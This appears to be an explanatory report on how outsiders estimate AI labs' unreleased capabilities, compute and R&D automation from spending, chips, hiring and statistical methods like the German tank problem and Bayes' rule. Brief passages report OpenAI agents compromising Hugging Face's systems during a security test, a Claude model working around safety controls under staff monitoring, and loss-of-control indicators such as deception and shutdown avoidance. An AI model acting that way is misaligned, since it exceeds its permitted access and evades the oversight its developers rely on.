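# Estimating Unpublished AI Capabilities from Hiring, Spending, Government Briefings and Other Indirect Evidence

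## What do AI labs know that outsiders do not?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable AI models, the trained programs behind products like ChatGPT and Claude. Outsiders can use and test a model once it is on sale, but they cannot see models still in development or count the chips that run them, and they know little about how the companies do their research. Forecasts of AI progress depend on these facts, so forecasters, journalists and government analysts try to infer them from public evidence such as construction sites, company accounts, job advertisements, officials' remarks and share prices.

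The gap between AI companies' released and unreleased models may be large. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November 2026 that both companies held models far more powerful than any they had released. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. It is difficult for a forecaster to convert "far more powerful" into months or points on a scale.

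### Four hidden quantities

A hidden quantity is a number or fact that outsiders must infer, whether or not people inside a lab know it exactly. Four hidden quantities matter most to forecasts.

Labs know, among other things, how capable their best unreleased models are. Any projection of what AI will do next year should start from the strongest system that exists today, but the best public model is an older one.

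The internal-public gap is the distance between a lab's best unreleased model and the best public one, measured in months or in points on a capability scale. A common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, or standard tests. To illustrate the scale, Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best models with freely downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or about four months, and that 8 points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The internal-public gap needs to be tracked separately because changes in it distort the trend in public models. If a lab holds its models back for two months at the start of a year and for five months at the end, the public sees only nine months of progress that year, and someone who watches only releases will conclude that the field has slowed.

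Outsiders cannot see how much computing power, or compute, a lab has or how the lab divides it. A lab's total compute limits how large a model it can train and how many copies it can run. To add up different chips, analysts use H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Their estimates are often imprecise. Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind had between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, a wide range because outsiders do not know how Google splits its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other uses. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converted into an estimate of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

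Only part of a lab's compute goes into making better models, and only a small part of that is used to train the models it releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6 percent paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Someone who adds up the training costs of released models will therefore miss about nine-tenths of the spending on research compute.

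Finally, labs know more than outsiders about the extent and effect of AI R&D automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the use of AI to carry out parts of AI research and development, from proposing ideas and designing experiments to running them and analysing the results. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, progress could compound, and a forecast that extends the past trend would be too low. The paper also gives reasons why the speed-up might stay modest, including a shortage of compute for experiments and the difficulty of fitting AI tools into real work. A forecaster therefore wants to know both the share of the work that AI does and how much faster research goes as a result, since the second can't be inferred from the first alone.

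### From training run to release

The first stage of building a model is pre-training, in which a neural network running on thousands of chips learns to predict text and other data. Outsiders can see the buildings, power connections and chip orders, but the run itself leaves almost no public trace. Companies have a reason to keep it secret. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists early news of a new pre-training run among the information that would help a competitor.

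In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and improve its reasoning by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for success at tasks). Outsiders see about as little of this stage as they do of pre-training, unless something goes wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that take actions on their own) compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. *Path to Astra* (2026), published by OpenAI, describes how OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some for a model called Astra. Without the incident, outsiders would probably have heard nothing about Astra's training in those weeks.

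Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, often before release and sometimes instead of it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. Outsiders learned the February date afterwards, from Anthropic's documentation.

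Some evidence becomes public at this stage, usually because a company wants it to. In August 2025, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* pointed to an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level on a leading mathematics competition and that the public would not get for months. Mills notes that by November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. A result like that gives a lower bound on the hidden model's ability in mathematics, but it doesn't show how well the model does at other tasks, such as running a business or planning research.

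Outside testing often comes next. Some companies give early access to government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, or METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. These testers see more than the public does, but not always the finished product. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that they worked.

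Once a model is released, anyone with an account can run benchmarks on it, so its capability is largely no longer hidden. But a release can be partial. In 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 went without those safeguards to a small number of trusted partners. Public tests of Fable 5 on a blocked subject reveal the safeguards but little about the model's ability. Development also continues while a lab prepares a release. On 28 August 2026, six days before it released Astra, OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement-learning run that it had paused. It had also held back some larger runs for future versions of the model.

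### What companies publish and what they have stopped publishing

The main document that comes with a new model is the system card, in which the developer reports safety tests, capability tests and known faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers resistance to misuse in detail and has a section on safeguards for internal deployment, but its section on data and training describes the method in general terms and gives no figure for compute. Anthropic's cards are similar. The Mythos 5.1 card disclosed that monitoring of staff use had caught rare cases of the model working around safety controls. But according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic withheld the number of parameters (the adjustable values that make up a model), architecture, training data and training methods for Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

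Laws now require some reporting on internal use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers report on its risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and the European Union's Code of Practice asks signatories to describe how they use their models to develop others. Delaney and colleagues note that developers keep wide discretion over what goes into these reports. Many of the details go only to regulators. AI rules in general still concentrate on systems that outside customers use. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the deployment of these systems is more visible.

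Financial filings are newer and in some ways better, because they give spending figures. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu call such listing documents their best source so far. They used them to estimate that final training runs took 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai.

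AI companies now disclose less about the inputs to training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training compute among the most opaque topics. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the researchers rewrote many of the indicators between the two editions and scored a different set of companies. Individual cases are firmer evidence. AI21 Labs, one of the index's top scorers, disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model with 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, but gave no figure in 2025.

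At least one company has become more open about AI's role in research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures that outsiders would have struggled to estimate. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of coding-agent output a day at list prices, and agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

### Secret, unmeasured and scattered facts

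People inside AI labs know and withhold some of the answers outsiders want, though fewer than outsiders tend to assume. For example, OpenAI's managers know how many chips they rent, and somebody at Anthropic has the benchmark scores of its best unreleased model. Companies withhold such facts to protect their research strategy from rivals. Charnock and colleagues add that a company may also fear public or regulatory scrutiny if it admits how little humans supervise its models. Because these secret facts have true values, an outsider's estimate can later turn out right or wrong.

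Other facts are unknown even inside the labs because nobody has measured them. The clearest example is AI's effect on the pace of research. OpenAI calls its own measurements preliminary. Its number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but its available compute had also grown, and it expects overall progress to lag behind such activity counts. Chan and colleagues found little data on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI, or on whether safety teams gain as much from the tools as other teams do. Anthropic has reported a mean fourfold productivity uplift among staff who used Mythos Preview, but a person's productivity at a task is not the same as the speed at which models improve. An insider's claim that AI has doubled the pace of research is therefore an estimate, though an informed one.

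A model can also be more capable than a lab's tests can measure. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, so even OpenAI's staff could not tell from that score how far the model's ability exceeded the test. OpenAI also suspected that the model might have seen some of the material in training, and built a new test from 20 more recent flaws.

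Some facts are scattered among employees who each know a part and do not share it. Chan and colleagues point out that listing what AI agents may do inside a lab without human approval would require collecting the permissions from team after team. Access to the strongest models can vary by rank and project, so an engineer may honestly describe a company's AI as weaker than it is. One employee's account is therefore limited evidence. A reporter who interviews two dozen people may end up with a fuller picture than most of them have, though with some distortion.

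### Terms for weighing the evidence

A proxy is something observable that varies with a hidden quantity and so carries information about it. When OpenAI published a chart of its researchers' spending on agents, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed a steep climb from late July 2026 and guessed that this was when staff first got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The guess is reasonable, but spending could also have climbed because researchers were running more copies of a model they already had.

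A base rate is how often something has been true in comparable cases, and forecasters use it as a starting probability. If eight of a lab's last ten major models had spent at least a month in internal use before release, a forecaster would start at 80 percent for the next one and adjust from there.

Cheap talk is a statement that nobody can check and that the speaker loses nothing by making, such as an executive's remark that the next model will astonish people. A costly signal is an action that would be too expensive to take if the message it sends were false. A lab that stops training its best model over a safety concern sends a costly signal if its chips sit idle, because idle chips lose money. The signal is weaker if the lab uses those chips for other models. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, the compute allotted to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning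 work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2 percent within a week, and other models took up about 85 percent of the freed compute.

Revealed behaviour is what an actor does with its own money, staff or products, taken as evidence of what it believes. Researchers who run hundreds of dollars' worth of agents every day presumably find them useful, whatever they say in interviews. Unlike a signal, this behaviour need not have an audience, so it is harder to fake.

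### Matching proxies to hidden quantities

Any patient outsider can track some proxies. Chan and colleagues suggest that third parties start with the distribution of compute and the number of researchers, both of which they can estimate from public sources. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an analysis of 1,604 job postings by Chinese labs. Some evidence becomes public much sooner than other evidence. Seven weeks after the third quarter of 2026 closed, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending for that quarter at nearly $10 billion. The date a lab's staff first used a model may take half a year to become public. The table treats the amount of compute and how it is divided separately because the evidence for them differs. The delays in the table are rough and come from the cases above.

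| Hidden quantity | Candidate proxies | Typical delay | Main way of being misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of the best unreleased model | Proofs and other results credited to unreleased models; security incidents; outside testers' reports; staff accounts | Days for a result the company wants known; otherwise six weeks to six months | Companies pick which results to show, and strength in one field may not carry over to others |
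| Internal-public gap | Dates of first internal use in later system cards; sudden jumps in staff usage | Until release, and indefinitely for a model that never comes out | Past gaps come only from models that companies chose to release |
| Amount of compute | Chip shipments; capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips; power capacity; filings | Five to seven weeks after a quarter ends | Counting a parent company's chips as the lab's own |
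| Division of compute | Listing documents; charts that companies publish | Three months to a year or more | Taking the final training run for the whole research effort |
| Extent and effect of AI R&D automation | Spending on agents; experiments per researcher; job postings and headcount; staff surveys | About three weeks for OpenAI's August figures; no regular schedule elsewhere | Taking more activity for faster progress |

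## How can a hidden quantity be estimated from visible evidence?

To turn a proxy into an estimate, an analyst needs some account of how the hidden quantity produces what outsiders see. Statistics teachers often illustrate this with a case from the Second World War, when the Allies used the serial numbers on captured German tanks to estimate how many Germany was building.

### The German tank problem

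Suppose an army numbers its tanks from 1 up to an unknown total, N, and its enemy captures k of them at random. The highest serial number among the captured tanks is m. N cannot be lower than m and is probably somewhat higher. The standard estimate is:

N = m + m/k − 1

If the captured tanks are numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60, the highest number (m) is 60, the number of tanks (k) is 4, and the estimate is 60 + 60/4 − 1 = 74. France (2026), in *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent*, explains the formula in terms of gaps. There are 56 unseen numbers below 60, and the captured tanks divide them into four gaps averaging 14 numbers each. Nothing distinguishes the gap above 60 from the others, so the best guess is that it is also 14 numbers long.

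A sample of four leaves a lot of doubt. Even if there were 125 tanks, the highest of four captured serial numbers would be 60 or lower about 5 percent of the time. The typical error is roughly the total number of tanks divided by the number captured, so with 20 captured tanks it falls to about 5 percent of the total.

In early 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London began to study markings on captured German equipment, first tyres and then tanks, trucks and rockets. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) compares the division's estimates of monthly tank production with the figures Allied intelligence had used and with German records that became available after the war.

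| Month | Tanks built, according to German records | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate by Allied intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The serial-number estimate for June 1940 was 39 percent too high, but the intelligence estimate was about eight times the true figure. The intelligence agencies had prewar production data, secret sources and prisoners' accounts, but these contradicted each other so badly that an analyst could find support for any output figure and usually settled on one that seemed reasonable. Forecasters working from rumours about unreleased AI models are in much the same position.

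German factories numbered tank chassis in blocks of 100 and often left the top of a block unused, so applying the formula directly would have overestimated the number of tanks. The analysts noticed the problem because the captured numbers clustered near the bottom of the blocks. For the Mark II tank, 42 percent fell in the lowest quarter of a block and only 10 percent in the highest. The analysts used this pattern to estimate how many numbers the factories had skipped.

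The method can also fail if the other side knows about it. Cook's *Military intelligence from serial numbers* retells a story from the book *Rocket Men*. In 1958, the Americans expected the Soviet Union to have 400 Bison bombers soon, partly because a Bison at a May Day parade in Moscow carried a high serial number. The Soviets knew the Americans were watching and had inflated the serial number. The Americans could not check the numbering from a single observation, and the number agreed with what they already believed.

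### A measurement model

Most proxies for what happens inside AI labs are not serial numbers. A more general approach is to treat the proxy as a straight line plus error:

proxy = a + b × hidden quantity + noise

Here a is the level of the proxy when the hidden quantity is zero. The slope, b, is how much the proxy rises when the hidden quantity rises by one unit. Noise is everything else that moves the proxy. The analyst estimates the hidden quantity by subtracting a from the observed proxy and dividing the result by b. This divides the noise by b as well, so a proxy that barely responds to the hidden quantity gives a very uncertain estimate. Share prices have this weakness, since many things besides a lab's secret progress move them.

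The relationship between visible evidence and a hidden quantity is usually estimated from past cases in which both became known. Shortly before the Normandy landings, the Allies wanted to know how many Panther tanks Germany was making. Analysts in London had only two Panthers to examine, but each rubber tyre on the wheels was marked with the number of the mould that had shaped it. They used these numbers to estimate how many moulds the tyre makers had. They already had estimates of both moulds and production for three other types of tank, so they knew roughly how many tanks were made per mould. Applying that ratio to the Panther gave about 270 tanks a month for February 1944, and a separate calculation from British tyre makers' experience gave a similar figure. German records later showed that the actual number was 276. The estimate was probably this close partly by luck, because it assumed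 that the tyre plants were working at full capacity.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used the same approach to estimate how many parameters closed AI models have. A model can't work out an obscure fact by reasoning and has to store it, so larger models tend to know more such facts. Li put about 1,300 questions to 93 models of known size, fitted a line between their scores and the logarithm of their size, and used the line to convert closed models' scores into sizes. To test the method, Li left out each of the 93 models in turn and estimated its size from the others. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72 percent of the models.

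Small changes in the line greatly change such estimates. In the first version of the paper, a tenfold increase in size raised a model's score by only 0.147, on a scale with a maximum of 1. On that line, a score of 0.65 corresponds to about 3.3 trillion parameters and a score of 0.72 to about 10 trillion. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that Li's code had stopped the score for any difficulty level from falling below zero, which raised the scores of small models that guessed wrongly. Without that floor, the line was nearly twice as steep. After the replicators also removed ambiguous and faulty questions, about 9 percent of the total, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from nearly 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. They had little confidence in the lower figure either.

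Even a well-measured slope is useful only while the relation holds. The London analysts estimated production of the V-1 flying bomb from the serial numbers on its parts, because the numbering of finished bombs was too complicated. Their estimate of 13,000 bombs built by the time of the first launch against England was close to the true figure of about 12,000. Then a shortage of sheet metal slowed final assembly while factories went on making parts. The analysts estimated 18,000 bombs for June and July 1944, when the true number was probably 6,000 at most. They saw that their figures did not fit the rate of launches, but they never found out why during the war. An analyst who infers a lab's working compute from chip deliveries would make the same mistake if the chips were still in a warehouse for lack of electricity.

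An analyst can look for such shifts where both numbers are known. Li found that, among open models of a given size, knowledge of obscure facts had hardly changed with release date, and the replication confirmed this. But the relation between size and knowledge could shift for closed models without outsiders noticing, for instance if developers stopped training them on obscure material.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

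Much of the evidence about AI labs is not numerical. It may be a news report, a resignation or an official's remark. Bayes' rule offers a way to weigh such evidence. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes trials of it at the CIA in this form:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a smaller AI company has an unreleased model better than any public one. A journalist then reports that the company has such a model. The forecaster judges that this report was four times as likely to appear if the model exists as if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 4 to 9, which is a probability of 31 percent. A second, independent report of the same strength raises the odds to 16 to 9, or 64 percent.

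But if both journalists relied on the same employee and the second added nothing, the second report was just as likely whether or not the employee was right. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 31 percent. If the second journalist also checked a few details with someone else, the forecaster might give the second report an intermediate ratio, such as 1.5, which would raise the probability to 40 percent.

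To judge a likelihood ratio, Zlotnick's analysts supposed each hypothesis true in turn and asked how likely the evidence would then be. It is easy to forget to do this for the alternative hypothesis. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives an example from the CIA's work on the Middle East in the 1970s. An Israeli minister said that the country's economy was one of war and scarcity. An analyst might judge this statement 99 percent likely if Israel was planning to attack Syria. But if it was also 80 percent likely without any such plan, it would raise a 10 percent probability of attack only to 12 percent. Executives' promises about their next model are usually weak evidence because they too are likely whether or not the hypothesis is true, whereas an action that would be expensive to fake can have a much higher ratio.

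Zlotnick also discusses evidence that can change the thing it is evidence of. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. The warning was more likely if missiles were on their way, but Kennedy hoped it would keep them out. Similarly, if a government publicly warns an AI company about a dangerous unreleased model, the warning suggests the model exists but also gives the company a reason to delay its release. For such cases, Zlotnick advises analysts to start from even odds and judge directly what the odds should be after the evidence.

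### Why many proxies may amount to few

When several proxies point the same way, a forecaster is right to become more confident, but by how much depends on whether their errors are related. For n equally noisy proxies whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r, the effective number of independent proxies is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Averaging n independent proxies divides the variance of the error by n. If the errors have a positive pairwise correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, so the average is only as accurate as an average of fewer independent proxies. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) treats the problem more generally.

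Four proxies whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with one another provide as much information as 4 divided by 2.8, or about 1.4, independent proxies. Averaging them reduces the typical error by only about 16 percent, compared with 50 percent for four independent proxies. Adding more proxies with the same correlation hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would provide less information than 1.7 independent ones.

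The r in the formula is the correlation between the proxies' errors. Two good proxies for a lab's compute will rise together simply because the compute is growing, which is harmless. But the combined estimate is less reliable if both proxies share an error, perhaps because they rely on the same estimate of Nvidia's shipments. Outsiders can rarely measure r, so they have to judge it by tracing where each figure came from.

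When proxies' errors have a correlation of 0.6, a fifth proxy of the same kind adds almost nothing, but one whose errors have a different cause can add a lot. The London analysts based their tank estimates on chassis numbers, which had awkward gaps, and checked the estimates against a separate count based on engine numbers. Analysts who estimate a lab's compute from chip sales might be able to check their estimate against electricity records in the same way.

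### Delay

Evidence describes the past, and its age varies widely. The London division's tyre study of July 1944 covered production only up to the first quarter of 1943, whereas the division's estimates of V-2 rocket production were about two weeks old. An analyst has to work out what date each piece of evidence refers to and allow for growth since then. If a lab's compute doubles every nine months, a figure that was correct six months ago is now too low by a factor of about 1.6.

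Evidence about intentions goes out of date because people change their minds. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Zlotnick points out that even an analyst who believed these assurances should have given them less weight as the weeks went by. Similarly, a lab's statement in March that it has no plans to release a model is poor evidence about its plans in September. To account for this, Schweitzer's office dropped old evidence and recalculated its probabilities from a fixed period of recent reports.

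### Selective observation

The tank formula assumes that every tank is equally likely to be captured. Simon (2023), in *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem*, warns that the formula's uncertainty range leaves out the risk that this assumption is false. The assumption was often false. For example, aircraft tyres made up 15 percent of German tyre production but almost 60 percent of the first sample, because many of the tyres came from planes shot down over Britain. The analysts noticed this and treated aircraft and truck tyres separately.

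They did worse with assault guns, guns mounted on tank chassis. Ruggles and Brodie report that the estimates for 1942 and 1943 were 71 and 62 percent too low, largely because the teams in the field preferred to record tanks. One collector was known as "Panther-happy". The first estimate of V-2 rockets was 670, against a true figure of 1,900. Germany had used up many early rockets in tests. These had a separate series of serial numbers, and none landed in England or Belgium for the Allies to examine. Outsiders who study only released AI models similarly miss those that never leave the lab.

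Outsiders learn much of what they know about AI labs because somebody chose to publish or leak it, and the likelihood ratio should account for that choice. Suppose a strong model would solve 30 percent of a certain class of open mathematical problems and a weak one 5 percent. If a lab names one problem in advance and its model solves it, the likelihood ratio in favour of the strong model is 6. But outsiders seldom learn how many problems a lab tried. If the lab quietly tried 20 and announced only that it had solved one, the ratio drops to about 1.6, because a strong model would almost certainly solve at least one of the 20 and a weak model would do so 64 percent of the time, assuming the attempts are independent.

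Leaks have a selection problem too, because employees who talk to reporters may be more worried or more excited than their colleagues. A forecaster who hears from ten alarmed employees should ask how many alarmed employees a company of that size would have in an ordinary month.

### Patterns found after the fact

Analysts also select evidence themselves. Someone who compares 40 unrelated data series with the dates of past model releases should expect about two of them to pass the usual 5 percent test for a real relationship by chance. If the analyst then publishes only those two, they will look like real relationships. With so few major releases to check against, a false pattern can go undetected for years.

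Choices about method cause the same problem. In reply to the replication, Li published the results of several combinations of scoring rules and comparison models, and the estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li had chosen settings by how well they fitted the open models, whose sizes are known. But the replicators had found another setting that fitted those models slightly better and gave estimates for the closed models that seemed very low to them, so a good fit was not enough to validate the estimates. Li conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and the current version of the paper gives ranges.

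Hindsight makes old evidence look stronger than it was. Zlotnick describes a large country that threatens a small neighbour, moves troops to the border and then invades. Afterwards, the troop movements look like an obvious warning. But after weeks of threats, an analyst at the time would have expected them even if the large country only meant to intimidate its neighbour, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

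### Indications and warning

Intelligence agencies guard against some of these errors with a method called indications and warning. Before the evidence arrives, analysts list what they would expect to see under each hypothesis, then watch for those signs. This makes it harder to interpret whatever happens as support for what they already believed.

The hypotheses have to be specific enough to turn out true or false. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* uses one from August 1969, that the Soviet Union would try to destroy China's nuclear capabilities within the next month. "The lab is far ahead" is too vague to test, but "The lab has a model at least 8 ECI points above the best public one on 1 March" can be tested if someone eventually publishes the score.

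The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from February 2026, applies the method to the danger that people lose control of an AI system. It calls the signs on the list indicators and each documented sighting of one an indication. It uses seven indicators, including deception and attempts to avoid shutdown, and a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. The institute found that all seven had already appeared in experiments, research or deployed products, so another isolated indication is weak evidence of a change. The warning level depends more on how often the behaviour appears outside research and how much harm it does.

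Estimating a hidden quantity also requires adding probabilities to the list. The table uses the earlier example of the smaller AI company that may have an unreleased model better than any public one. The probabilities are invented, and each covers the next three months.

| Possible evidence | Probability if the model exists | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio if seen | Likelihood ratio if not seen |
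|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company announces a result that no public model can match | 40% | 10% | 4 | 0.67 |
| An outside tester describes an unusually strong new model | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.78 |
| Reporters learn that the company's staff use a rival's model for their own coding | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| An executive promises that the next model will be a big step | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The last column is included because the absence of a sign is also evidence. Schweitzer compares it to the Sherlock Holmes story in which the key clue is that a dog did not bark, and notes that analysts tend to miss such clues because news reports cover events. Suppose the company announces a remarkable result but no tester describes a strong new model. If the two signs are independent, a 10 percent starting probability rises to 26 percent, instead of the 31 percent the announcement alone would give.

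Two forecasters will rarely agree on numbers like these, but they can use the table to find where they disagree. One may think that a company without a strong model would almost never announce such a result, while the other thinks companies exaggerate all the time. They can then check how often past announcements turned out to be true.

The CIA's experience supports the method only modestly. Schweitzer reports that the calculations moved towards a strong probability of peace earlier than the analysts' intuition did, and that peace was the correct forecast each time. But none of the wars the office was watching for broke out during the studies, so nobody learned whether the method would have warned of one. AI forecasters can test their lists more often, because companies release new models several times a year and sometimes disclose when their staff began using them.

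## What do spending, chips and electricity reveal?

A company can keep a model secret more easily than it can hide the money, chips and electricity used to build it. Outsiders can therefore use these inputs to estimate the model's capability. Money pays for the use of chips, which carry out arithmetic operations. Some of those operations go into the lab's largest training run, and a larger run should produce a more capable model.

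The evidence gets weaker at each step from spending to capability. Outsiders can often observe spending, because companies report it to investors or journalists uncover it. They usually have to calculate the number of chips by assuming a price or power draw for each one. The number of operations depends on how fully the lab uses its chips, and the size of the largest run depends on how the lab divides its compute. Outsiders rarely observe either, so they assume both. To estimate a model's capability from the size of its run, they also have to assume that the past relationship between the two still holds.

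### Electricity and buildings

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the compute of five leading labs. OpenAI is the easiest case because it disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

The amount of computing a gigawatt supports depends on the chips. An H100, with its share of the server and other computing equipment, draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs nearly 700 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does 2.5 times as much computing, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,200 H100-equivalents. OpenAI has not said how many of each it rents, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling about three months earlier.

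This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the true number is between 1.25 million and 2.19 million. Part of the uncertainty is about what OpenAI meant by 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI allows a 10 percent chance that the figure includes cooling and other building systems, which would mean the chips had less power.

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's computing power from its spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at typical rental prices implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the estimate from electricity. The estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from electricity. The spending method requires guessing how fast the bill grew within each year, so Epoch AI relies on the electricity figures.

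Anthropic has not disclosed its power capacity. Epoch AI's estimate starts from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small, so Epoch AI used a wide range. The memo also fits poorly with Anthropic's reported cloud spending. By the memo's figures, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but it spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less because it uses many chips designed by Amazon and Google.

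Analysts can check such figures by measuring data centres one at a time. Satellite images show when a building goes up and how much cooling equipment it has. The amount of cooling is a rough guide to the building's power use, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Permits for generators and grid connections can also show a site's planned size. For Anthropic, the most useful site is Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that the campus held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic was probably the only large user, and it rented many other chips elsewhere, so a total above one million is plausible.

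Satellite images can also help show when computing capacity came online. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, reported one gigawatt of computing capacity at the end of March 2026 but gave no figure for the previous December. Epoch AI used a model based on satellite images to estimate that SpaceX's newer site, Colossus 2, was still running only its first 110,000 chips in January.

### Chip sales

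Google and Meta own most of their chips, so Epoch AI starts with what they bought. It estimates sales mainly from the revenue that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom report. Counting chips alone would mislead because new ones are much faster. Broadcom makes Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and Epoch AI estimates that it shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The combined computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled, to the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100 chips.

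Chips also take time to go into service after a sale. The cloud company CoreWeave said in 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that it had cut this to weeks. Overheating reportedly delayed many GB200 systems by months early in 2025. The delay matters a lot when sales are growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if the typical delay was one quarter, but only 12 million if it was two.

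Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and had about 3.4 million running. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, but that half includes business customers' use of Google DeepMind's models. Epoch AI put Google DeepMind's share at 46 percent, with a range of 32 to 67 percent, and admits that this involved a good deal of guesswork.

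| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Starting point | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity it disclosed | Mix of chips; meaning of the power figure |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips | DeepMind's share of them |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of its power | Accuracy of a rival's figure |
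| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips | Share used for ranking posts and advertisements |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Two known data centres | Whether a new phase had started running |

SpaceXAI's range is the narrowest because nearly all its chips were in two places that outsiders could watch. Satellite images would do little to narrow the ranges for DeepMind and Meta's lab, because those ranges depend on how the parent companies divide their chips. OpenAI's range overlaps so much with DeepMind's that outsiders cannot say with confidence which lab had more compute.

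### From chips to the largest training run

An H100-equivalent measures theoretical computing speed. Epoch AI bases it on the H100's specification of 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format. At the 16-bit precision that developers often use for training, the chip's maximum speed is half that. Real training runs are slower still, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. A run's utilisation is the share of the theoretical speed that it achieves.

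Denain and Wu used this relation to convert the operations in a training run into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

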